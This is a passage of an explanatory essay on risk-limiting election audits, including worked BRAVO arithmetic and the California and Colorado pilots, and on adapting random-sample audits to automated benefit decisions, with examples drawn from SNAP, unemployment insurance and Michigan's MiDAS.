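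The errors Stark documented do not suggest that Trump won. The 11 missing sheets would have increased Biden's lead by 706 votes. Voters suing the state listed 2,871 ballots and printouts that they believed Fulton's recount had included two or three times, which would make 3,247 surplus votes. Even if all of those were for Biden, they would be far fewer than the statewide margin. However, the list was only a sample of a longer one, and Stark saw no reason to think the problems were confined to Fulton. The three counts make it unlikely that faulty scanners changed the winner, but Raffensperger could not have known from them that no votes were flipped, because votes could have been flipped before they were printed.

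The dispute has continued. The FBI seized Fulton's ballots in January 2026 and by July had assigned 260 analysts to check records, although none of the earlier audits, counts and lawsuits had changed the result (Groves, 2026, *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election*). In November a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the seized records (PBS News, 2026, *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records*). Another count of this paper is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the doubts are about how voters' choices reached the paper and whether any of it is missing. Georgia still counts votes from QR codes on the printouts. Its legislature had banned this from July 2026 but then delayed the change until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*).

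### Germany's ruling on expert knowledge

In the 2005 German federal election, about two million people voted on paperless machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The national measurement institute had tested the machines and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to release the test reports, citing the company's secrets.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that the use of the voting machines at issue had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. The court held that official approval could not replace such a check, and that publishing the test reports or the source code would not have been enough either. Only specialists can evaluate such material, and the tests take place long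 before anyone votes. The court did not order a new election, since nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned.

The ruling allows electronic machines if voters also leave a record that people can check, such as a scanned paper ballot or a printout that the voter sees before casting the vote. The court was probably too optimistic about printouts, but it ruled ten years before the Ann Arbor experiment. The court's standard is stricter than Rivest's in one respect. Rivest accepts cryptographic systems whose proofs only specialists can understand, while the court left open whether anything other than a readable record would be enough.

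### What would be the paper ballot of an AI decision?

For a benefits claim, the closest equivalent to a hand-marked ballot is the evidence of entitlement, such as payslips, an employer's record of hours or a doctor's letter. The agency has to keep these documents as they arrived. If a program misreads a payslip and enters £900 as £9,000, staff who later check the claim against the database will confirm the mistake, much as a recount on a paperless voting machine repeats an error in the recorded votes.

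A log written by the decision software is not an independent record. It can help engineers find the cause of a fault, but it may omit the fault, as the log in Humboldt did. Even a log that nobody can alter may contain a wrong figure. A model's explanation of its own decision is not independent either, because it comes from the software being checked. A model that misread the payslip may produce a clear, consistent explanation that the claimant earned too much.

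A form that software fills in is more like a printout from a ballot-marking device. An agency might use an AI phone assistant that interviews claimants, completes the form and asks them to confirm it. Many will probably miss errors, so the agency should keep a recording of the call. It could also ask claimants to compare each figure with their own payslips, since having a written list to compare against helped so much in Ann Arbor.

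A claimant can produce the payslip as evidence of an error, but a voter can't prove that a machine printed the wrong choice, because the ballot is secret. However, Humboldt could publish images of all its ballots because they carry no names, while an agency can't publish its claimants' files. Outsiders therefore can't recheck the agency's work as the volunteers did, so someone with a legal right to see the files, such as a state auditor, has to do it.

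How much such records can establish depends on whether a decision follows from facts and rules, requires judgement or relies on a forecast.

### Decisions that follow from facts and rules

Most decisions at the benefits agency with the claim-scoring model have a right answer, such as whether someone earned too much to receive a benefit in March. A qualified person can usually find that answer by deciding the case again from the documents and the law. The model's score predicts whether a claim is valid, and staff can establish that without waiting for future events.

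For each decision, the agency should keep the original evidence, the date each item arrived and the version of the rules that applied. It also needs a complete list of applications. If the intake software loses an application, as Humboldt's software lost a deck of ballots, there will be no refusal for anyone to appeal or review. The agency could number applications as they arrive, in a register that the decision software cannot change, and later compare the register with the decisions.

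The evidence must also be detailed enough to apply the rule. Robodebt used yearly incomes, which could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so even a careful official with only those figures could not have found the right answer. An agency that discards payslips after a program has read them may end up in a similar position. If it later discovers that the program misread thousands of them, it can't rely on its refusals but won't know which ones were wrong. This is like weak software independence, because the agency would have to ask everyone it refused for their evidence again, and some would no longer have it.

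### Decisions that require judgement

Qualified people can read the same file and disagree about whether a worker had good reason to leave a job, or whether an illness prevents someone from working. Such disagreements may be common, whereas hardly any ballots in Minnesota were too ambiguous to count.

Suppose two experienced reviewers decide 100 such cases separately and agree on 80. If the model also agrees with the first reviewer on 80, it may be no worse than the second reviewer. An agency that recorded only the first reviewer's decisions would count the other 20 as model errors, although some may have no single right answer. Cases where both reviewers agree with each other but not with the model would be stronger evidence of error.

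The record should therefore include the conclusions and reasons of at least two reviewers who each decided without seeing the model's answer or each other's. It should also include the written standard they applied and everything they relied on. If the case included an interview, the agency should keep the recording, because reviewers who read only an AI summary depend on what the software included. Agreement between reviewers is still weaker evidence than a payslip, since people with the same training may share the same prejudice. The agency could reduce this risk by including reviewers from outside its staff.

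### Forecasts

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and some child protection agencies use them to estimate whether a child will come to harm. No document in the case file can show whether the estimate is right, because the event has not happened yet. If officials act on the estimate, they may make it impossible to learn whether it was right.

Suppose a model rates 1,000 defendants as high risk, and judges detain 800 of them and release 200. Within a year, police arrest 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent. That figure may not apply to the other 800, because judges presumably released the people who seemed safest. The court's records are consistent with any arrest rate for the whole group from 6 per cent, if none of the detained defendants would have been arrested after release, to 86 per cent, if all of them would have been.

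The score can also influence what officials record as the outcome. A family with a high score may receive more visits from social workers, who then have more chances to find something wrong. The extra visits would make the forecast seem more accurate than it was.

A court or agency that uses forecasts should record each one before anyone acts on it, including the exact event and period it covers. It should also record what officials did, whether they had seen the forecast, and what happened afterwards. As far as possible, information about the outcome should come from people who don't know the forecast, such as hospital staff who treat injured children.

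Checking the score also requires cases that it did not influence. The agency could hide the score from staff in a random share of cases. Staff would still decide every case, so no one would be released or left in danger at random. They would probably release or leave alone some people with high scores, and the agency could see what happened to them. It would still learn nothing about people whom staff would detain with or without the score.

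Even good records of this kind support conclusions only about groups. They might show that 30 per cent of people with a certain score reoffend, but a detained person cannot prove that he would have been among the other 70 per cent. His detention depends on the software and on the official who trusted it, and he has no equivalent of a recount. A certifier that followed Rivest's reasoning about voting machines would either refuse to certify such systems or examine them much more strictly than systems that determine eligibility.

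The facts behind a forecast are easier to check than the forecast itself. If a risk score is partly based on the conviction of another man with the same name, court records can show the mistake before anyone is detained because of it.

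## How a risk-limiting audit works

An independent record is useful only if somebody checks it. Few states could afford to count every ballot by hand in every contest, so a risk-limiting audit starts with a random sample. Auditors enlarge the sample until it gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) says that Stark introduced the method in 2007.

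### What the audit guarantees

Before the audit, officials set a risk limit, which is the maximum chance that the audit will stop without a full hand count if the reported outcome is wrong. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would produce a different winner. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance of being corrected by a full hand count. This holds whether the cause was a bug, a badly prepared ballot file or an attack.

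The guarantee covers only who won. Stark (2022) points out in *ALPHA* that exact totals are practically impossible to get right, so auditors don't try to confirm them. If a candidate who reportedly won by 10 points really won by 8, the audit should still confirm the outcome. The audit also doesn't show that the scanner read any particular voter's ballot correctly.

A 5 per cent risk limit means that if the declared winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing to correct the result. People sometimes take it to mean a 5 per cent chance that the declared winner lost, and Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn against a similar misreading in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Suppose scanners report the wrong winner in 1 contest in 1,000. If officials audited every contest, at most 1 in 20,000 would still have the wrong winner afterwards. Nobody can calculate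 the real figure, because nobody knows how often scanners report the wrong winner. But an audit can't make a correct outcome wrong if the hand counters count accurately, because only a full hand count can change the result.

Karov and Naor, who have adapted the method to population censuses, note in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) that the audit also would not reveal voters who were ineligible or coerced.

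### What has to be in place

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The paper must be a trustworthy record of the votes. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, the audit "might be mere theater". The compliance audit has to supply that evidence.
- Auditors need a ballot manifest, a list of every batch of ballots, where it is and how many ballots it contains. The numbers must not come from the voting software alone. If Humboldt County had taken its list from the software that lost 197 ballots, no sample could have included them.
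- Auditors must choose ballots in a way that nobody can predict or rig, and that anyone can check afterwards.
- The audit must be able to change the outcome. The law has to require a full hand count when the evidence is too weak, and the result of that count has to replace the reported one.

Choosing ballots usually begins with dice. In Colorado, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die 20 times to produce a 20-digit number, the seed. A published program turns the seed into a long list of ballot numbers, and anyone who enters the same seed gets the same list. If the manifest lists three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot 254 is the 24th in the second batch. Officials should publish the results and the manifest before anyone rolls the dice. Otherwise, someone who knew which ballots the auditors would examine could change the records of the others.

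### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

A ballot-polling audit resembles an opinion poll, except that auditors sample ballots instead of people. They need to know the reported result but not how the scanner read each ballot. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) designed the best-known method, BRAVO, for elections where the candidate with the most votes wins.

Suppose there are two candidates, and the winner reportedly received 55 per cent of the vote and the loser 45 per cent. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit works like this:

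1. The auditors start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random and read it by eye. The ballot then goes back into the pool, so they may draw it again.
3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.1, which is 2 × 0.55. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 0.9, which is 2 × 0.45. A blank or invalid vote leaves the score unchanged.
4. If the score has reached 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05, they stop and the reported outcome stands.
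5. Otherwise they draw another ballot. They may give up at any point and count all the ballots by hand.

The multipliers are ratios of two probabilities. A randomly drawn ballot has a 55 per cent chance of being for the winner if the reported shares are right, and a 50 per cent chance if the contest was a tie. Dividing 0.55 by 0.50 gives 1.1. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio, like the one DNA software calculates. A score of 20 means the sample is 20 times more probable if the reported shares are right than if the contest was tied.

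If the first 32 ballots were all for the winner, the audit would end after those 32. After 600 ballots, a split of 330 to 270 gives a score just above 20, while 325 to 275 gives only 7.4. An even split gives 0.05, which is far too low to stop the audit.

### Why a wrong winner rarely passes

Auditors check the score after every ballot. The limit of 1 in 20 covers the chance that a wrong result passes at any of these checks, even if there are hundreds.

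Suppose the contest was really a tie, which is the hardest wrong outcome to detect. Half the ballots multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average each ballot multiplies it by 1. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with £1 and go home if they reach £20. Because the game is fair, they will have £1,000 between them on average, however long they play. If more than 50 of them reached £20 on average, those players alone would hold more than £1,000 on average, which is impossible because nobody's money can fall below zero. So on average, at most 50 of the 1,000, or 1 in 20, can reach £20. Stark's proof makes this argument precise using Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939.

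If the reported winner really lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. If that candidate's true share was 45 per cent instead of the reported 55, the chance is at most 1 in 8,000.

### Where the figure of 600 ballots comes from

The expected sample is easier to calculate with natural logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.0953 and that of 0.9 is about −0.1054. If the reported shares are right, each ballot changes the logarithm of the score by an average of

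0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050.

The audit stops when the score reaches 20, whose natural logarithm is 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0050 gives about 600 ballots. The last ballot usually takes the score slightly past 20, and a formula in *RAIRE* (2019) that allows for this gives 608.

This is an average. About half of audits would finish within roughly 460 ballots, but one in ten would need more than about 1,200. Officials who plan to sample exactly 600 will often have to draw more.

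The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit needs to examine. In 2008 Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1 per cent of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit with a 10 per cent risk limit could have confirmed his victory with about 97 ballots. For 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

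BRAVO works less well when the reported winner is correct but the reported shares are wrong. Rivest's *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a candidate who reportedly has 70 per cent of 50,000 votes but really has 60 per cent. The multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6, and the score tends to fall even though the candidate won comfortably, so the audit would probably end in a full hand count. Stark's newer method, ALPHA, avoids most of this unnecessary counting by estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn.

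Officials also prefer to fetch hundreds of ballots at once, and may check the score only at the end of each round. The score might pass the threshold at ballot 22 but fall below it by the time they check at ballot 40, so the auditors continue unnecessarily. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) presents a stopping rule for rounds that needs about half as many ballots as BRAVO does when the score is checked only at the end of each round.

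### Comparing each ballot with the machine's reading

In a ballot-level comparison audit, the scanner must export its reading of every ballot before the auditors draw their sample. They first check that these readings add up to the reported totals. Then they draw ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's reading.

This takes far fewer ballots. Suppose the scanner reports 5,500 votes for one candidate and 4,500 for the other. For the reported winner not to have won, the scanner must have given that candidate at least 500 votes that belonged to the loser, which is 5 per cent of the ballots. A random sample of 59 ballots has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic that applies to testing for rare faults. (If the scanner instead misread blank ballots as votes for the winner, it must have misread 1,000 of them, which would be easier to find.)

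Scanners sometimes misread faint or messy marks, so ordering a full hand count after a single error would be impractical. Lindeman and Stark give a rule that tolerates some errors but needs a slightly larger sample. Adjusted to a 5 per cent risk limit, it requires about 62 ballots at a 10-point margin if every hand reading matches the scanner's. If the scanner recorded a vote for the winner on a ballot that is actually blank, the auditors need about 14 more ballots. If the ballot shows a vote for the loser, they need about 70 more, because a working scanner should almost never make that mistake.

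Polling audits need more ballots than comparison audits because they use less information. In a polling audit, a ballot for the loser counts against the reported outcome, even though 45 per cent of ballots should be for the loser if the reported count is right. In a comparison audit, the same ballot supports the outcome if the scanner also read it as a vote for the loser.

The difference grows as the margin shrinks. The figures below are for a 5 per cent risk limit and assume that the reported results are exactly right:

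| Margin | Expected ballots, polling (BRAVO) | Ballots, comparison with no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 31 |
| 10 points | 600 | 62 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.5 points | 240,000 | 1,250 |

Halving the margin doubles the comparison sample but quadruples the polling sample. At a 1-point margin, the polling multipliers are 1.01 and 0.99, so each ballot changes the score very little. Ballots for the two candidates are also almost equally common, so most of these small changes cancel out.

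Many counties cannot do comparison audits because they can't match a scanner's readings to individual sheets of paper. Polling-place scanners drop ballots into the box in no particular order, to protect secrecy. A county can solve this by scanning all its ballots again on a machine that keeps them in order. Merced County, California, did something similar in 2011, when it made images of all 7,120 ballots in a city election and used a doctoral student's software to interpret them. Auditors compared 198 of those readings with the paper and found no differences. The software's count had the same winners as the official one, so the audit supported both results.

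### From four pilots to statewide audits

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes the first four risk-limiting audits, which three California counties held in 2008. All four used a risk limit of 25 per cent, and none led to a full hand count.

| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Ballots examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 4,336 |
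| Yolo, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 2,585 |
| Marin, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 3,347 |
| Santa Cruz, county supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 7,105 |

These samples are large because the auditors had to count whole batches. In Yolo they counted six batches, but comparing individual ballots would have required only six or seven ballots. Counting for Marin's Measure A took a day and three-quarters and cost $1,501, or about 35 cents a ballot, excluding the statistician's time. Much of that time went to retyping results that the county's software could not export in a usable form. Hall and colleagues concluded that their methods were too complex for routine large-scale use.

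Methods that sample single ballots made audits much simpler. *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit* (Singer and McBurnett, 2018) reports that the county's June 2018 pilot used BRAVO with a 20 per cent risk limit and cost less than $4,000. Colorado has held statewide audits since 2017, three years after the original deadline in a 2009 law. In Rhode Island, a 2017 law required them from 2020.

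Stark counted fifteen states in 2022 whose laws authorised or required such audits. That count is more than four years old and includes states that authorise an audit without requiring one, so the number that require them in 2026 may be well below fifteen. Rules also differ on whether the audit must finish before the result becomes official. If it can finish afterwards, a full hand count may come too late to change who takes office.

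### Audits in name only

Many American audits check a fixed share of precincts and then stop. California law has long required counties to count 1 per cent of precincts by hand. Suppose a county has 500 precincts and faulty scanners in 20 of them have changed the winner. A random sample of five precincts would miss all 20 about 81 per cent of the time. Even if the auditors found the fault, most of the state laws that Hall and colleagues reviewed in 2009 did not require them to count further.

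Some audits called "risk-limiting" have not provided the guarantee. Boulder County, Colorado, held one in 2008 that was meant to have a large chance of finding at least one error if the outcome was wrong. It found errors in some contests but had no rule for enlarging the sample. Its calculations also assumed that no more than 20 per cent of the votes in any batch could be wrong, but that same November Humboldt's software lost an entire batch. McBurnett, who helped design the Boulder audit, replied that the county had a fixed budget and chose to spend more of it on the larger contests. That was a sensible use of the money, but the audit still did not limit the risk.

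Legislators have made similar mistakes. A New Jersey law required audits with "99% statistical power" when the state's machines produced no paper to audit. Colorado's 2009 law defined a wrong outcome as one that differed from a "full recount", which might have let officials run the same ballots through the same faulty scanners again. Hall and colleagues proposed requiring a full manual count instead.

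A harder dispute concerns audits that follow every statistical step but rely on paper records that may be wrong. Stark argues that no audit of machine-marked ballots, such as Georgia's in 2020, can limit the risk of declaring the wrong winner. Karov and Naor assume in their formal definition that the paper is correct and leave others to check this, so an audit of machine-marked ballots could qualify as risk-limiting under it.

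Both definitions are coherent, but the public is likely to understand "risk-limiting" in Stark's sense. Singer and McBurnett call their procedure a "tabulation audit", which is a more accurate name when nobody has established that the paper trail is reliable. Officials who call an audit "risk-limiting" should publish the compliance audit with the result.

### Contests that nobody audits

An audit of the contest for governor does not limit the risk in the contest for sheriff, even if both are on the same ballot. In Orange County, only three of the five countywide contests had a risk limit. The other two were the closest, and the auditors only recorded how much evidence the sample provided for them. The county set no risk limit for these two because it did not want a pilot to require thousands of ballots, but voters have the most reason to want an audit when a contest is close.

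Ottoboni and colleagues explain that auditors can use one sample for many contests without weakening the guarantee. They keep checking ballots until every contest has passed. At a 5 per cent risk limit, a contest with the wrong winner has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that every contest passes can't be higher. Lindeman and Stark estimate that a single polling audit of about 3,860 ballots could confirm every statewide contest in California at a 10 per cent risk limit, if each winner really had at least 52 per cent of the vote.

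Local contests are harder to include because they appear on few ballots. Long ballots cause a similar problem. Most Orange County ballots had three sheets, so auditors had to fetch an average of about 2.78 sheets to find one that contained a given contest.

Officials who cannot audit every contest could choose some at random after publishing the results. If they audit 10 out of 50, a contest with a wrong outcome has a 20 per cent chance of being selected, and so at least a 19 per cent chance of being corrected at a 5 per cent risk limit. This is much lower than the 95 per cent minimum when every contest is audited, but an attacker would not know which contests were safe to alter. In Colorado the secretary of state selects at least one statewide contest and one other contest in each county. Any official with this power could avoid an embarrassing contest, so there is good reason to choose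 some contests by rolling dice.

### The cost of close contests

A polling audit of a contest with a 1-point margin needs to check about 60,000 ballots. At Marin's cost of 35 cents a ballot, that would be $21,000, but finding 60,000 individual ballots would take longer than counting whole batches. In a county contest with 20,000 ballots, officials might as well count them all.

Supporters of these audits reply that close contests need more evidence, and that easy contests take very little work to audit. They can also point to comparison audits, which need only 620 ballots at the same margin. But counties without suitable equipment often have to compare whole batches, which can mean reading even more ballots than polling does. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reports an estimate that a batch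 audit in Connecticut at a 1-point margin would require people to read more than 500,000 ballots. Its figure for comparing single ballots is about 1,200, higher than 620 probably because it allows for some scanning errors.

One proposed compromise is for scanners that print a random identifying number on each ballot. Auditors would draw a ballot from the box, read its number and look up the scanner's reading, so they would never have to search for a particular ballot. They would also have to check for repeated numbers, because if several ballots had the same number, a rigged scanner could record false votes under numbers that appear on no ballot, and the auditors could never catch those votes by drawing ballots. In Connecticut, at a 1-point margin, this method would need 55 per cent fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

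Counting the ballots in every batch for the manifest may take longer than sampling. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this counting takes 95 to 99 per cent of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. Officials can't guess the batch sizes, because an error in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. Orange County weighed each batch on a precision scale as it scanned the ballots, which added almost no time. The count from weighing was within two sheets of the scanner's count for every batch.

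Fuller and colleagues would accept rougher weights, check the scanner's batch sizes against them, and then hand-count a random sample of batches. For a comparison audit in California at a 3-point margin, they calculate that this would cut the total time by a factor of about 438. That figure comes from a model of the work, and counties may save less time in practice.

### Do audits make people trust the result?

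Lindeman and Stark argue that audits can increase public confidence because anyone can check the arithmetic with a pencil and paper. This is plausible, but they don't measure voters' confidence. Hall and colleagues' pilots were meant to find out which methods were practical and what resources they needed, not whether voters trusted the results more.

Georgia's hand count did not end the dispute over its 2020 election. This is weak evidence about audits in general, because the state's paper records had defects and nobody knows how many more people would have rejected the result without the count.

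A badly planned audit could also reduce trust. If the winner really won by 10 points but officials draw only 100 ballots, the loser will be ahead in the sample about 13 per cent of the time. Officials should then draw more ballots, but the loser's supporters may already be sharing the first figures. With 600 ballots, the chance falls below 1 per cent. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) recommends making the first sample large enough that such misleading results are very unlikely, even if a smaller one would save work on average.

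Audits would be worth holding even if they changed no one's mind, because they can correct a wrong result. Officials should be careful about promoting them mainly as a way to reassure voters, since someone who needs a reassuring answer has a reason to stop before the full hand count.

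## Auditing AI decisions by sampling cases

A benefits agency can check its decisions much as election officials check a vote count. It draws a random sample of past cases, and qualified people decide each one again from the evidence. Two American programmes have worked this way for decades.

### Food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. States review about 50,000 of their SNAP cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. One sample comes from households that receive benefits. A separate USDA notice describes another sample, which comes from cases that a state denied, suspended or ended.

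Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bar reviewers from a case if they took part in the original decision, discussed the case with staff who did, or know the people in it. Staff from the local office normally can't act as reviewers.

For fiscal 2025, USDA (2026) reported an error rate of 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6 per cent or more must pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of their residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Grocery Dive, a trade publication, reported that all but ten states were over the threshold. However, a state can choose to use its 2026 rate instead.

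That much money depends on an average of about 1,000 cases per state, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* compares the result to an opinion poll with a margin of error. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 5.5 per cent would have about a one in four chance of measuring 6 per cent or more. USDA measures errors in dollars, so the real chance differs. In a risk-limiting audit, officials would draw more cases until the evidence was strong enough.

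High stakes also give states a reason to cheat. In fiscal 2017, three state agencies settled accusations that they had falsified their review data to win federal bonuses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. States also complain that it is harder to fix the causes of errors quickly because USDA limits how closely reviewers may work with the staff who set SNAP policy.

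The 6 per cent threshold applies only to payments, so wrongly turning away an eligible family does not count towards it. A state could lower its payment error rate by asking applicants for more documents, while more eligible people gave up or were denied.

### Unemployment insurance

Federal regulations require states to run a similar programme for unemployment insurance, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. State staff audit 360 payments a year in the ten smallest programmes and 480 in the others, or about 24,000 nationally, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. They also audit 450 denials per state, 150 of each of three types. A monetary denial means the claimant earned too little before claiming. A separation denial concerns how the job ended, such as dismissal for misconduct. A nonseparation denial concerns something else, such as whether the claimant was looking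 for work.

The auditors do more than reread the file. They try to contact the claimant, the employers and anyone else who may have relevant information, such as a doctor or a trade union. The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a filing on the programme's methods, gives these results for the year to June 2023:

| Type of denial | Denials | Audited | Wrong | Wrong and not yet corrected |
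|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Separation | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.9% | 10.8% |

These rates imply about 743,000 wrongful denials in one year, although one person can receive several. By the time of the audit, appeals or the agency itself had corrected only about one in six of these denials.

O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, looks for the causes state by state. In Georgia, 35 per cent of monetary denials were wrong, and incorrect wage figures accounted for 98 per cent of those errors. In a separate sample of paid claims, Georgia's wage figures were right only half the time. Software that used the same figures would reach the same wrong answers faster, so auditors have good reason to contact employers and claimants again.

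Auditors did not interview the claimant in 43 to 57 per cent of the denials they audited, depending on the type of denial. They can often find the answer from other sources, but the published rates assume that the claimants they did not interview are like the others. Interviewing by telephone may also affect the results. In a 1991 trial in four states, auditors found nearly the same overpayment rate by telephone as in visits in one state, but in the other three the telephone rate was only about 60 per cent of the rate from visits. Auditors now interview fewer than 1 in 200 denied claimants in person, so they may be missing some errors.

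The law also treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Programmes must keep improper payments below 10 per cent, and the Department of Labor uses the same limit to judge states. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts 2025 overpayments at 12.65 per cent and underpayments at 0.50 per cent. Their sum has exceeded 10 per cent in 19 of the 22 years since 2004. It excludes wrongful denials, because the programme does not put a dollar value on them. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study estimating that wrongful denials cost workers over 3 per cent of all regular state benefits. At 2025 spending, that would be roughly $1.1 billion, compared with $179 million in reported underpayments.

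Years of measurement have not reduced wrongful denials. The rate of wrongful separation denials rose from 7.6 per cent in 2002 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, according to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). States correct the wrongful denials in the sample where the law allows, but a high rate doesn't oblige them to review that year's other denials.

### Five cases from Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency could have discovered MiDAS's errors by checking a very small sample of cases. The software compared employers' wage reports with past claims and, like Robodebt, could spread a period's wages evenly over the weeks in it. When the figures did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could record fraud if no answer arrived within about ten days. The state then demanded repayment, with penalties of up to four times the amount. Staff later reviewed 22,427 fraud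 findings that the software had made on its own and, according to widely reported figures, 93 per cent of them were wrong.

At that rate, a random sample of five findings would include at least four wrong ones about 96 per cent of the time. One official could have checked five in a day. The federal programme was not designed for such a check. It samples about 150 nonseparation denials a year in each state, for all reasons together. Many of MiDAS's accusations concerned benefits that people had already received, so the sample probably included few of them. When an agency automates a new kind of decision, it should sample that kind separately, starting in the first week.

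### An audit that can lead to a full review

The federal programmes estimate error rates from samples. An agency could use the same kind of sample to run a risk-limiting audit, which would also determine what happens next.

Suppose the software at the benefits agency with the claim-scoring model has denied 10,000 claims. The agency must show that fewer than 2 per cent of the denials, or 200, were wrong, with a risk limit of 5 per cent. The audit would work like this:

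1. The auditor fixes the list of denials before anyone rolls the dice that determine the sample, and starts with a score of 1.
2. The auditor draws a denial at random. It stays on the list, so the auditor may draw it again.
3. A qualified person redetermines the claim. If the denial was right, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153. If it was wrong, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, and the agency pays the claimant.
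4. If the score reaches 20, the agency has passed.
5. Otherwise the auditor draws another denial. If the score still hasn't reached 20 when the agency runs out of time or money for sampling, staff must review every denial.

The multipliers compare an error rate of 0.5 per cent with one of 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, the score stays the same on average, as a gambler's money does in a fair game, since 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. By the argument about gamblers in the previous section, an agency at or above the 2 per cent limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

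If every denial in the sample is right, the score reaches 20 at the 198th case. Each error adds about 92 cases, so the agency needs 290 with one error and 382 with two. What usually happens depends on the true error rate:

| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrongful denials | Likely course of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | Passes after about 370 cases on average |
| 1% | 100 | Passes after about 2,550 cases on average |
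| 1.5% | 150 | Has about a 22 per cent chance of passing |
| 12% | 1,200 | Almost certainly ends in a full review |

An agency with an error rate of 1.5 per cent is within the limit but will probably have to review every case. An agency that expects a rate near 1 per cent could instead use multipliers of about 1.0102 and 0.5. It would then need 296 cases if there were no errors, but only about 960 on average if the true rate were 1 per cent. The agency has to choose the multipliers before the first draw, or it could pick whichever pair suited the cases it had already seen.

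At ten claims a day, one reviewer would need about 20 working days to check 198 cases and more than four years to check all 10,000. The threat of a full review gives the agency a strong reason to be careful about what it automates. American unemployment agencies would fail this audit, because 11 to 13 per cent of their denials are wrong. A limit of 2 per cent may still be reasonable for automatic denials, because software can leave the difficult claims to staff.

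The auditor also needs a definition of "wrong". Suppose the agency denied a claim because the worker had resigned, and a reviewer finds that the worker was laid off but had earned too little to qualify. Federal auditors of unemployment denials check only the type of reason the state gave. The agency should probably count this denial as wrong too, because the claimant could argue only against the reason in the denial letter.

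Somebody has to set the limit before the audit, and agencies often leave such choices to vendors. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that agencies buying machine-learning systems usually have no say in how the system trades one kind of error against the other. It cites a study of open-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies. Most of the agencies had no record of which problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure success, so an auditor would have nothing to test the system against.

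Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose that audits have public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, a clear result such as pass or fail, and at least partly published findings. The audit of denials could meet all four conditions. But Lam and colleagues prefer to let an organisation run its own tests while the auditor checks the evidence, partly because auditors may be less critical of tests they ran themselves. Most of them worked for BABL AI, a company that performs such audits. For denials, it would be safer to follow SNAP, where an outside body itself decides a large share of the cases again. An auditor who checks only the paperwork might not notice that the agency's reviewers never phoned an employer.

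### Partial errors and continuous monitoring

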